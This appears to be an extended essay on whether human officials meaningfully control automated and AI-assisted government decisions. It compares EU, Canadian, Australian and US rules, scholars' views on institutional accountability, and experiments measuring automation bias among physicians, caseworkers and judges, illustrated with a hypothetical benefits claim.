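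Recommendations do not qualify as preparatory because, in the European Commission's view, a specific recommendation on a case plays a decisive role even when an official makes the final choice. A delegated decision on whether someone gets a benefit is not exempt either. A few procedural steps that take effect without an official may still be exempt, because the Commission would exempt software that spots incomplete forms so that they go back to the applicant.

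An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The evaluation has to involve prediction, assessment or judgement, so grouping claimants by age is not necessarily profiling. A model that estimated how likely Ms Lane was to be hiding income would be profiling her, even if the council used the estimate only to sort its files. The profiling rule can also protect officials. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for departures from past recruitment decisions might have qualified for exemption, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

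### Human oversight and the delayed timetable

Article 14, the main human safeguard for high-risk systems, requires providers to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

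The duty to give overseers authority addresses one cause of nominal approval. But neither article says how much time an overseer must have for each case, and Article 14 does not require a person to decide each one. A council could in principle let a high-risk system refuse claims while Mr Shah monitored it and stepped in where necessary, though data-protection law restricts solely automated decisions. Canada's Level III requirement is stricter on this point because a person must make the final decision.

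None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It did not change the four conditions or Article 14. Systems already on the market before the rules apply generally do not have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission's draft gives systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

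The guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The narrow reading of the exemptions could therefore still change.

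### Who measures the risk

Both regimes let an interested party make the assessment. The Canadian text of 2024 gives the task to the senior official in charge of the programme that will use the system, unless the head of the department names someone else. In the EU, the provider decides whether its own product is exempt from the high-risk rules, and an exemption saves it the cost of complying with them. In Canada, even an honest assessment can produce a low score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that has never examined how its system treats disabled claimants could therefore score lower than one that checked and found a problem.

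Defenders reply that an outside assessor would have to rely on the programme for most of the facts. They can add that neither regime lets the assessor work in secret. Canadian departments must publish their assessments, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends consulting affected groups, where possible, during peer review at Levels II to IV. An EU provider that claims an exemption must record its reasons and register the system in a public database. National authorities can ask for the reasons, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules. The European Union shortened the registration form in 2026 but still requires providers to record their reasons and register.

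Publication and fines should deter the worst abuses. They are less use against honest underestimates of risk, because the strength of the checks depends on the result of the assessment. In the Canadian scheme as it stood in 2024, peer review started at Level II and senior approval at Level III. A system that belonged at Level III but scored Level I would get neither, so the people most likely to notice the mistake would not review it. Giving unknown answers the highest score instead of the lowest would help, and so would sending a random sample of Level I assessments to outside reviewers. Both would take little work compared with reviewing everything.

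### When a preparatory task settles the outcome

Ms Lane's claim can fail because of how software handles her paperwork before anyone assesses it. If software files the employer's letter under "identity documents", Mr Shah may never open it, and he will refuse her claim in good faith on the evidence he has seen. If software returns her form as incomplete and she misses a deadline, the council may not assess the claim. The provider intended both tasks as clerical work, but either could affect the outcome more than the official's judgment does.

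In its draft, the European Commission looks at whether a system materially influences the decision, whatever the provider calls the task. It treats components that together influence an individual decision as a single system, so a provider cannot split a recommendation into several harmless-looking steps and claim an exemption for each. The same applies to AI agents that work through linked actions.

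This works against disguised recommendations, but it doesn't fully deal with the case of the misfiled letter. The provider classifies the system by its intended purpose before anyone uses it, and the filing software, which was never meant to influence anything, affected the decision only because it failed. Defenders can fairly reply that clerks misfile letters too, and that treating every filing system as high-risk would waste the attention this approach is meant to save. A sensible compromise would exempt filing systems but require the authority to check samples of their work, especially in files that ended in refusal. Canada's directive comes closer to this, because it applies to systems that support decisions and requires monitoring even at Level I.

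A Canadian assessment suggests that protection at that level can be weak. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that manages Employment Insurance work gives it a score of 30, which is Level I. The system's tasks include sorting and prioritising files, and the process puts active claims first. If a client asks about a file, officers go ahead with a recalculation. But Level I requires no notice that a system is involved, and people who don't know that software sorted the files have less reason to ask.

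### When small decisions add up

A fault that underpays 20,000 claimants by £5 a week deprives them of £5.2 million a year, though each underpayment looks like a Level I problem on its own. Few claimants will think £5 worth an appeal. Small decisions can also add up for one person. One system asks Ms Lane for another payslip, a second flags her for inspection because she replied late, and a third holds back her payment until the inspection is over. Each step is minor and reversible, but after all three she is two months behind with the rent. The EU's rule on combined systems would help only if the three systems jointly influenced the same decision, and a council could easily treat these as separate decisions.

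The Canadian assessment takes some account of scale. It includes effects on communities as well as individuals, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests reviewing an assessment more often when a system handles many cases or affects many people. However, high volume does not by itself move a system to a higher level.

Defenders have a better answer than the scoring rules alone suggest, which is that the proportionate safeguard against errors like the £5 fault is regular testing of the system's results, with a duty to trace and repay everyone affected. Putting a person back into each case would not reveal the fault, because an official who sees one file at a time cannot tell that 20,000 others contain the same error. Somebody comparing payments across the whole caseload could find it in an afternoon. Ms Lane's three delays are harder to catch, because someone has to follow the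 claimant from one system to the next, and assessing each system separately gives nobody that job.

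## The view that institutions, not case-by-case reviewers, should answer

The official who cannot spot the £5 underpayments from his own files also did not choose the software that caused them. Several scholars conclude that the law should stop relying on him and that the people who chose the system, set its aims and decided how thoroughly to test it should answer for its results. In Ms Lane's case, that would mean the head of the benefits service, who bought the software, and the councillors who approved the purchase, rather than Mr Shah.

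Scholars who agree on this draw very different conclusions. Sceptics think governments use human reviewers as an excuse to run systems they should not run at all. A more permissive group of American legal scholars thinks agencies can hand many decisions to well-tested software, whether or not a person approves each one.

### What rules on human oversight ask for

The sceptical case owes most to Ben Green of the University of Michigan. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend a human check on individual outputs. They comprised 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court rulings on American tools that score families or criminal defendants for risk. Green gathered them from searches, academic writing and news reports, so his counts show which approaches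 exist better than how common each one is. He sorted the documents by their central demand:

| Central demand | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A token human step is enough to avoid the rule |
| Human discretion over the result | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No document defines it, and its usual ingredients are ineffective or very hard to achieve |

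Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known rule against solely automated decisions. Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision in high-impact cases belongs with the rules on discretion. Human input usually counts as "meaningful" if the person has the authority to disagree with the system, understands how it works, and considers all the evidence.

Green's objections rest on experiments and field studies of people working with algorithms, mostly statistical scores and face-recognition software rather than language models. He also cites contrary evidence from an evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

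Green also objects that oversight rules shift blame down to the people with the least control. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that produced the system blamed its operators, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated properly, but he thinks the chief and the vendors were more responsible.

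Green thinks courts can make a similar mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a statistical score of a defendant's risk of re-arrest, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, and needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion if it does. This argument is a little too simple, since a score might affect the outcome of a few close cases without determining any. But neither the judge nor an appeal court can easily tell when that has happened.

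### Green's proposal to test the system and its overseers first

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it in high-stakes decisions, rather than simply remove the reviewer and keep the software. He would prohibit some uses, including face recognition by police, however accurate the software. For the rest, he considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the system. Trust requires published code and training data, and tests of accuracy and fairness that become stricter as the stakes rise.

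| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy system** | Software decides, mainly or alone | People decide; software helps only where research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy system** | People decide; software helps only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

This view allows delegated decisions where a rule settles the matter and the software is reliable. Green warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. The decision on Ms Lane's back pay needs discretion, so the council would have to keep Mr Shah as the decision-maker and show that any software he used improved his decisions.

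In an invented trial, the council takes 1,000 old claims for which a panel of senior officials has settled the right answer. Officials working alone get 60 wrong and the software alone gets 50 wrong, but officials who see the software's recommendation get 70 wrong, because they accept some of its mistakes and override some of its correct answers. Testing the software alone would have made it look like an improvement. Under Green's proposal, the council could not introduce the recommendations. He would have developers run early experiments with members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and later ones with the officials who would use the system. Monitoring would continue after launch, because officials' habits change. Green found no existing policy that required testing people and software together before use.

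The agency would then publish its justification and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must first report on its likely effects, and the Council discusses the report at a public meeting.

Councillors can approve a report without reading it properly, just as Mr Shah can approve a refusal, so their approval could be nominal too. The proposal still has an advantage, because councillors decide on a system once, while Mr Shah may have ninety claims to close by the evening. Expense is a more serious problem, because a small council may be unable to afford trials like these and would probably need to use results from a larger authority with similar claims and staff.

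### Choices made before the reviewer arrives

Green's examples mostly involve a score or a match that someone can accept or reject. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, management professor Santoro (2026) extends the criticism to agentic systems that act continuously. By the time a reviewer sees an output, other people have chosen the system's objective, its data and the trade-offs it may make. Santoro uses the term "oversight fallacy" for holding people accountable for visible results while ignoring those earlier choices.

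He illustrates it with an invented city where one platform coordinates traffic, energy, policing and budgets. The platform sends more patrols to areas with more recorded incidents, the patrols record more incidents, and the new records seem to confirm its predictions. Meanwhile, investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. A reviewer who examined any single patrol order would find nothing wrong with it.

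Ms Lane's council could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If it tells its software to minimise overpayments and sets no target for wrongful refusals, the software will tend to refuse doubtful claims. Mr Shah can reverse Ms Lane's refusal if he notices the letter, but he cannot change the software's aim. Santoro would call this a political failure, because nobody with a mandate has decided how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in return for fewer overpayments. He distinguishes it from administrative failures such as poor data or bad calibration, which technical staff can fix.

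He proposes setting limits before deployment on what the system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must retrain it or shut it down. The limits on acting alone include human review of high-stakes or unusual cases, so he keeps the case reviewer as one safeguard among several. His city is hypothetical, and he gives no data on how often this kind of failure happens. His argument about aims seems right even without such data, since a reviewer can only work with the choices that the system's designers have left open.

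### The argument that an algorithm is a measuring instrument

The permissive scholars also focus on the people who design and authorise a system, but they find this reassuring. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) asked whether current law allowed American agencies to use machine learning, including statistical models that make decisions without a person. They concluded that this use fitted comfortably within existing doctrine, but added that legality is not the only test.

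Congress may give an agency power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and courts have accepted principles as vague as the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a goal this precise must pass the test if such vague principles do. They compare the algorithm to a thermometer that food regulators use to find the right temperature for storing fish. In a case about radio ownership, a federal court let the communications regulator rely on a private company's audience figures because the regulator still decided what the public interest required. Software also lacks the self-interest that makes courts wary of giving public power to private firms.

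The comparison with a thermometer works less well for Ms Lane. People agree on what temperature is, but the council has no agreed quantity for judging whether £900 of back pay misrepresents her income, so its software has to do more than measure. The council can either answer that question in advance for everybody, which removes the discretion, or train a model on past decisions, which will copy what officials used to do.

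Coglianese and Lehr's account of control is also open to Green's criticism. They note that officials can reject a rule that an algorithm proposes, change the algorithm's specification or switch it off, and they argue that people keep ultimate control as long as an official has to sign the rule. They are writing about general rules, not individual claims, but a signature is still little evidence of control if the official cannot tell whether the rule is a good one.

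### How many errors the law will tolerate

American law also gives people a right to due process before the government takes away something they are entitled to. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. Coglianese and Lehr expect the risk of error to settle most disputes about algorithms. If software makes fewer mistakes than officials, the case for a hearing before each decision weakens.

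Courts have not set an acceptable error rate. In *Mathews*, the Court was satisfied with a 3.3% reversal rate on appeal, while other courts have found rates around 50% too high. Rulings on rates between those figures are inconsistent. One court called an error rate of almost 19% a slight risk, but another treated a rate of less than 12% as a high risk.

Reversals also undercount mistakes, because many people never appeal. Suppose officials make 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and 33 of those claimants appeal and win. The reversal rate is 3.3%, but the true error rate is 10%. Software that got 7% of test cases wrong would look worse than the officials even though it was more accurate. Agencies would therefore have to measure officials and software the same way, which is useful advice whatever one thinks of automation.

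Coglianese and Lehr concede that an earlier ruling, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), might still prevent machine learning from deciding state welfare claims. That case gave welfare recipients the right to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. This exception is important because benefits are among the most common subjects of automated decisions. Another part of their argument is now outdated. They expected courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, including one that let it use algorithms, but the Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, as Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*.

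### Whether anyone has a right to a human decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, tested four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider harm to society. He found that none justifies a general right. He also thinks people exaggerate the contrast between human and machine decisions. People design and train the machine, so the dispute is about when people take part rather than whether they do. Santoro makes much the same observation and finds it alarming.

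Huq gives one example in which a person corrected an automated error and another in which people did worse than a machine. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, abandoned a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to relying on human judgment, which found far fewer of them.

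Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court. In statistics, a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes, so about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be valid are valid. This right would protect claimants as a group better than it would protect Ms Lane, because a model can be well calibrated overall and still miss her employer's letter. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes Huq's lesson to be that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Supporters of the right to be heard can accept that no general right exists and still claim one where the law leaves an official a choice.

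### AI as a way to understand government

Caputo argues that AI could make agencies easier to hold to account. As governments take on more technical problems, they need more expertise, which courts, legislators and the public find harder to follow. Caputo calls this the "capability-accountability trap". The usual legal response has been to demand fuller records and more procedure, but these have also become hard to follow. For example, the United States recently took three years to change one number in an air-quality standard, after processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page preamble.

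Caputo wants a "scrutable" state, where outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who was responsible for it. General-purpose AI could help overseers question a large record with less effort by translating technical material and bringing out assumptions. Caputo also proposes three legal changes. Each agency would keep a dossier on every AI system it used in a decision, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule a system applies would require new procedure. Courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its system against set standards, not because of its expertise.

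The rule on updates fills a gap, because a vendor's new version can change who gets a benefit without anyone amending the scheme. Deferring to audits is riskier. Santoro thinks audits come too late, and an audit that measures average accuracy could protect an agency from a claimant with an unusual case. Caputo's hopes for AI-assisted oversight also depend on summaries that include the fact that matters, which the summary of Ms Lane's file left out.

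### Governments that have already delegated

Australia has put responsibility on institutions since 2001, when its parliament added a provision to social security law that lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make any decision an officer could make under that law. By late 2025, 64 Australian statutes contained provisions on automated decisions. The usual justification is that automation makes decisions more efficient and consistent. Most of the software is simple and rule-based, such as a program that calculates a payment from a formula. The 2026 disability-insurance bill would go further by also covering discretionary decisions.

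The United States government has told its agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Caputo, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". These figures cover every kind of AI use, so they do not show how many decisions agencies have delegated to AI.

The United Arab Emirates announced a plan in April 2026 for AI agents to run government services. Yet *The right to human decision* (2026) lists the country, along with the United States, China and the European Union, among the governments and blocs that have endorsed a person's final authority over important AI decisions. The two positions are compatible if a person reviews a decision only when someone contests it, but that arrangement depends heavily on whether people know that software decided their case.

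### Four agencies out of 23

In October 2025, Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, checked what 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions reported publicly about automated decision-making. Reviewers searched each agency's website as a member of the public might. The OAIC published the results in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* on 21 January 2026, according to Sparke Helmore's *Automated decision-making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

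Only four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions: the tax office, Services Australia, and the veterans' affairs and health departments. None of the four made clear how it used the software. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. No agency had published a policy on automated decisions, although one referred to a policy that the reviewers could not find.

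These results don't prove that 19 agencies were hiding automated decisions, because an agency may have authority to automate without using it, and the reviewers did not ask agencies what they did. For most of the 19, they found no outside evidence of use. In the text, they count two agencies that probably automated decisions without disclosing it, but their table of results shows outside evidence for three. One regulator's website stated that it did not use AI in decisions without human oversight, but the reviewers learned from other sources that the regulator calculated fees automatically.

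The finding is still a problem for anyone who wants institutions to answer for these decisions. A parliament or court cannot question the head of an agency about a system it has never heard of, and claimants cannot compare their refusals to find a common fault. The problem is worse for the permissive scholars, who accept having no official on each case in exchange for scrutiny of the system. Australian agencies have delegated decisions in this way for 25 years, but scrutiny of the systems has hardly begun.

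Defenders can reply that the rules were unclear. The OAIC acknowledged that its guidance had never told agencies to disclose automation, and it promised to correct this. New privacy rules will require organisations to disclose some automated decisions, and the government is working on a wider framework. Defenders can add that secrecy weakens case-by-case review just as badly, since Ms Lane will not ask for a person to review her case if she thinks a person has already decided it.

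Both points are fair, but guidance alone may not change much when an agency gains nothing by disclosing. Green's requirement that agencies publish a justification before using a system offers more protection, because an agency cannot get permission by keeping quiet. Someone would still have to look for systems that agencies run without permission, and would need the power to demand answers as well as search websites.

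### Four questions that divide the three views

The three views disagree about whether an official who receives advice from a system still makes the decision. People who want human judgement think the official does, provided he has the time and authority to disagree. Canada's risk-based rules are based on much the same assumption at their higher levels. Green would want evidence from a trial before accepting it.

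They also differ over whose reasons a drafted record contains. If a language model writes Mr Shah's file note, those who value his judgement need the note to report what he thought. European regulators would ask whether the draft changed Ms Lane's position or only improved Mr Shah's wording. An institutional reformer may care more about a reliable log of what the system did, which could be accurate even if the note is wrong.

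Governments and scholars set different limits on what an authority can safely delegate. Germany bases the limit on discretion, and Canada bases it on likely harm. Coglianese and Lehr would look largely at error rates. Green considers both discretion and the quality of the system and, like Santoro, wants someone to answer for the choice to delegate at all.

A supervisor may not be able to control a system that works faster than he does. The EU's rules rely on people who can understand a system and stop it. Coglianese and Lehr admit that officials may be unable to follow a fast system as it runs, but think the power to change or disable it afterwards will usually be enough. That may be true of a benefit that the council can repay, but it is much harder to accept for an aircraft, because a later fix can't undo a crash.

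## Does an official who receives AI analysis or a recommendation still decide?

Mr Shah still decides Ms Lane's claim, in the sense that matters to her, if he would reject a wrong recommendation. His authority to reject it doesn't show that he would. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. Most of the recent trials tested doctors, whose diagnoses experts can mark as right or wrong. A few tested benefits caseworkers or people checking court files, whose work is closer to Mr Shah's.

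### Wrong advice from language models

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary medical resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

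Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnoses and reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If those three account for the whole gap, physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the errors was probably larger.

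The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether those who received wrong advice would have done better alone.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, included such a group. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps but do not decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

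Unaided caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time scored 76%, and even a chatbot that was right only 53% to 73% of the time raised the average to 57%. But on the 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, seeing one cut accuracy by 18 points from the unaided group's 38%. The drop was largest on easy questions, which most of the unaided group answered correctly. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy on these by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have accepted an error they could have avoided on their own.

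The caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every chatbot suggestion was correct, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. They reported following the chatbot about 70% of the time. Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good chatbots and bad ones, and the caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

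An official who rejects three in ten AI recommendations has not handed over the decision. But his rejections don't protect claimants much if he would reject the same share whether the system was good or bad.

Warnings about particular cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 points higher, although the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Each rating was an average from three other language models, so some physicians may have deferred to the rating instead of the recommendation. That would still be an improvement when the rating was correct, but the higher score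 is weak evidence that physicians used their own judgement more.

### Advice with sources attached

Developers often add citations so that users can check what a model has written. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own.

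Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. Of their 736 answers, they corrected 110 and changed 23 from right to wrong. Some of the gain could have come from a second look, because no physician reconsidered an answer without seeing the model's.

In 48 cases, the physician was initially right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Even so, a source that seems to support a wrong answer looks like a serious hazard, because careful users are supposed to check sources.

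A study of court work, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can give the creditor a default judgment without a trial. Court staff first have to check that the claim meets certain legal requirements, for instance that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. In Los Angeles, attorneys spend about four minutes per case checking more than a dozen of these requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases and inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum in 10%.

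Worledge and colleagues then randomly divided 66 law students into two groups and gave each student 12 cases to review, with up to ten minutes for each. One group worked from the files alone. The other also saw a language model's recommendation on every requirement, linked to highlighted quotations and tables in the documents. The assisted students judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the model's mistakes but accepted a few on points that unaided students had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, assisted students scored higher than both the unaided students and the model alone, but the researchers did not show that the advantage over the model was statistically significant.

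The students improved mainly by raising fewer false objections to valid claims. They also became much better at spotting creditors who asked the court for more than they had originally claimed, catching 17 of 18, while the unaided group caught 11. They caught nine of the 11 gravest defects, the ones that should end a case, and the unaided group caught eight.

The kind of citation probably explains some of the contrast with the dermatology study. A reader can see whether a highlighted sentence in a court file gives the date of the last payment, but a textbook passage can be accurate and relevant without establishing that a particular patient has the disease. Both kinds of citation help people check what a system has used, but not what it has left out. If the recommendation to refuse Ms Lane's claim cites three payslips, Mr Shah can confirm every figure in seconds and still not learn that there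 is a letter from her employer.

### Experiments before language models

Older experiments mostly used statistical predictions, and some found less deference to machines than one might expect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments.

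The second experiment, with 904 people, also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype about a group and disregarding it when it doesn't. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but the civil servants in the third experiment did not follow advice selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were wary because Dutch authorities had recently faced a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used in childcare benefits.

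Selective adherence is a particular problem when overrides are used as a safeguard. Suppose Mr Shah questions recommendations to refuse people who remind him of himself, and signs the rest without question. His override rate will suggest careful review, but he will be protecting only some claimants.

Studies disagree partly because they define automation bias differently. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc looked for people who trusted a machine more than a human expert. By that test, Mr Shah doesn't show the bias if he would defer just as readily to a mistaken colleague, but Ms Lane still loses her benefit. Chanda and colleagues use the term only for nearly indiscriminate deference. They therefore conclude that their physicians did not show it, even though the physicians switched from right answers to wrong ones in about a third of the cases where they could have.

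Counting how often people agree with wrong advice can also overstate the advice's influence, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. *From Text to Trust* (2025) corrects for this by calculating how often people who never saw an AI's wrong recommendations would have agreed with them anyway. With one way of presenting a language model's analysis beside the recommendations, people agreed with the wrong ones less often than that baseline.

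*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, mostly with systems older than today's language models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

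The dermatology study fits this pattern. Its figures imply that the model alone was right on 87.5% of the answers. The physicians were right on 82.6%, so they would have scored higher by copying the model every time. Having a person make the final decision can therefore be a reason to expect more errors as well as fewer. A hospital would still need to know in advance that the model was better on its own patients before adopting copying as a policy.

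### Child-welfare screeners and judges

People in experiments have no real claimant to consider and will not have to answer for a mistake. Staff who screen calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County make real decisions, and for a time the Allegheny Family Screening Tool showed them some miscalculated statistical risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined whether the screeners noticed. It found that they changed their behaviour when the county introduced the tool, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

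According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, the tool had miscalculated information about families' past contact with child welfare services, but the screeners could look up the correct information themselves. The study is therefore better evidence for giving officials the underlying records than for the idea that officials can sense a bad score. The screeners followed wrong scores less often, but the study doesn't show that they rejected all of them.

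In a randomised trial in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge deciding whether to release people after their arrest received a statistical risk assessment and a recommendation in some cases but not others. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. By that measure, the judge still decided. A sceptic could object, as Green did to the use of risk scores in *State v. Loomis*, that an assessment with so little effect does little to justify its cost.

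A trial of this kind may not predict what happens once every file carries a score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its model that judges become more responsive to recommendations as they see them in a larger share of their cases. This is not a finding about real judges, but it is plausible, because a judge who must decide half of her cases without a score stays in practice.

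Use of an AI tool can also fall over time. *Helping the Helpers*, an evaluation of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, although the chatbot had improved accuracy in a randomised trial.

### Why the findings differ

Being able to check the advice against something else seems to matter most. The Allegheny screeners had the correct records. The food-stamp caseworkers had been asked not to use outside tools, so they could check the chatbot only against their memory of the rules. Pathologists can look at the tissue sample itself. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which an image-reading model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error.

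But an AI's suggestion can still mislead people who have the evidence in front of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, describes an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Twenty-seven radiologists examined 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience.

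An obvious remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the system's. This is meant to guard against anchoring, the tendency of a first figure or opinion to pull later judgements towards it. *Man and machine* (2026) lists anchoring among the biases that researchers have found in judges working without AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether the order matters by randomly assigning 70 American physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or only after writing down their own assessment.

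Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the advice. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored about as well as either group, so these results seem to count against making people judge first only when the advice is nearly always good. In that case, anything that makes people slower to accept it will tend to reduce accuracy. The trial provides little evidence about what happens when the advice is bad, which is when judging first ought to help.

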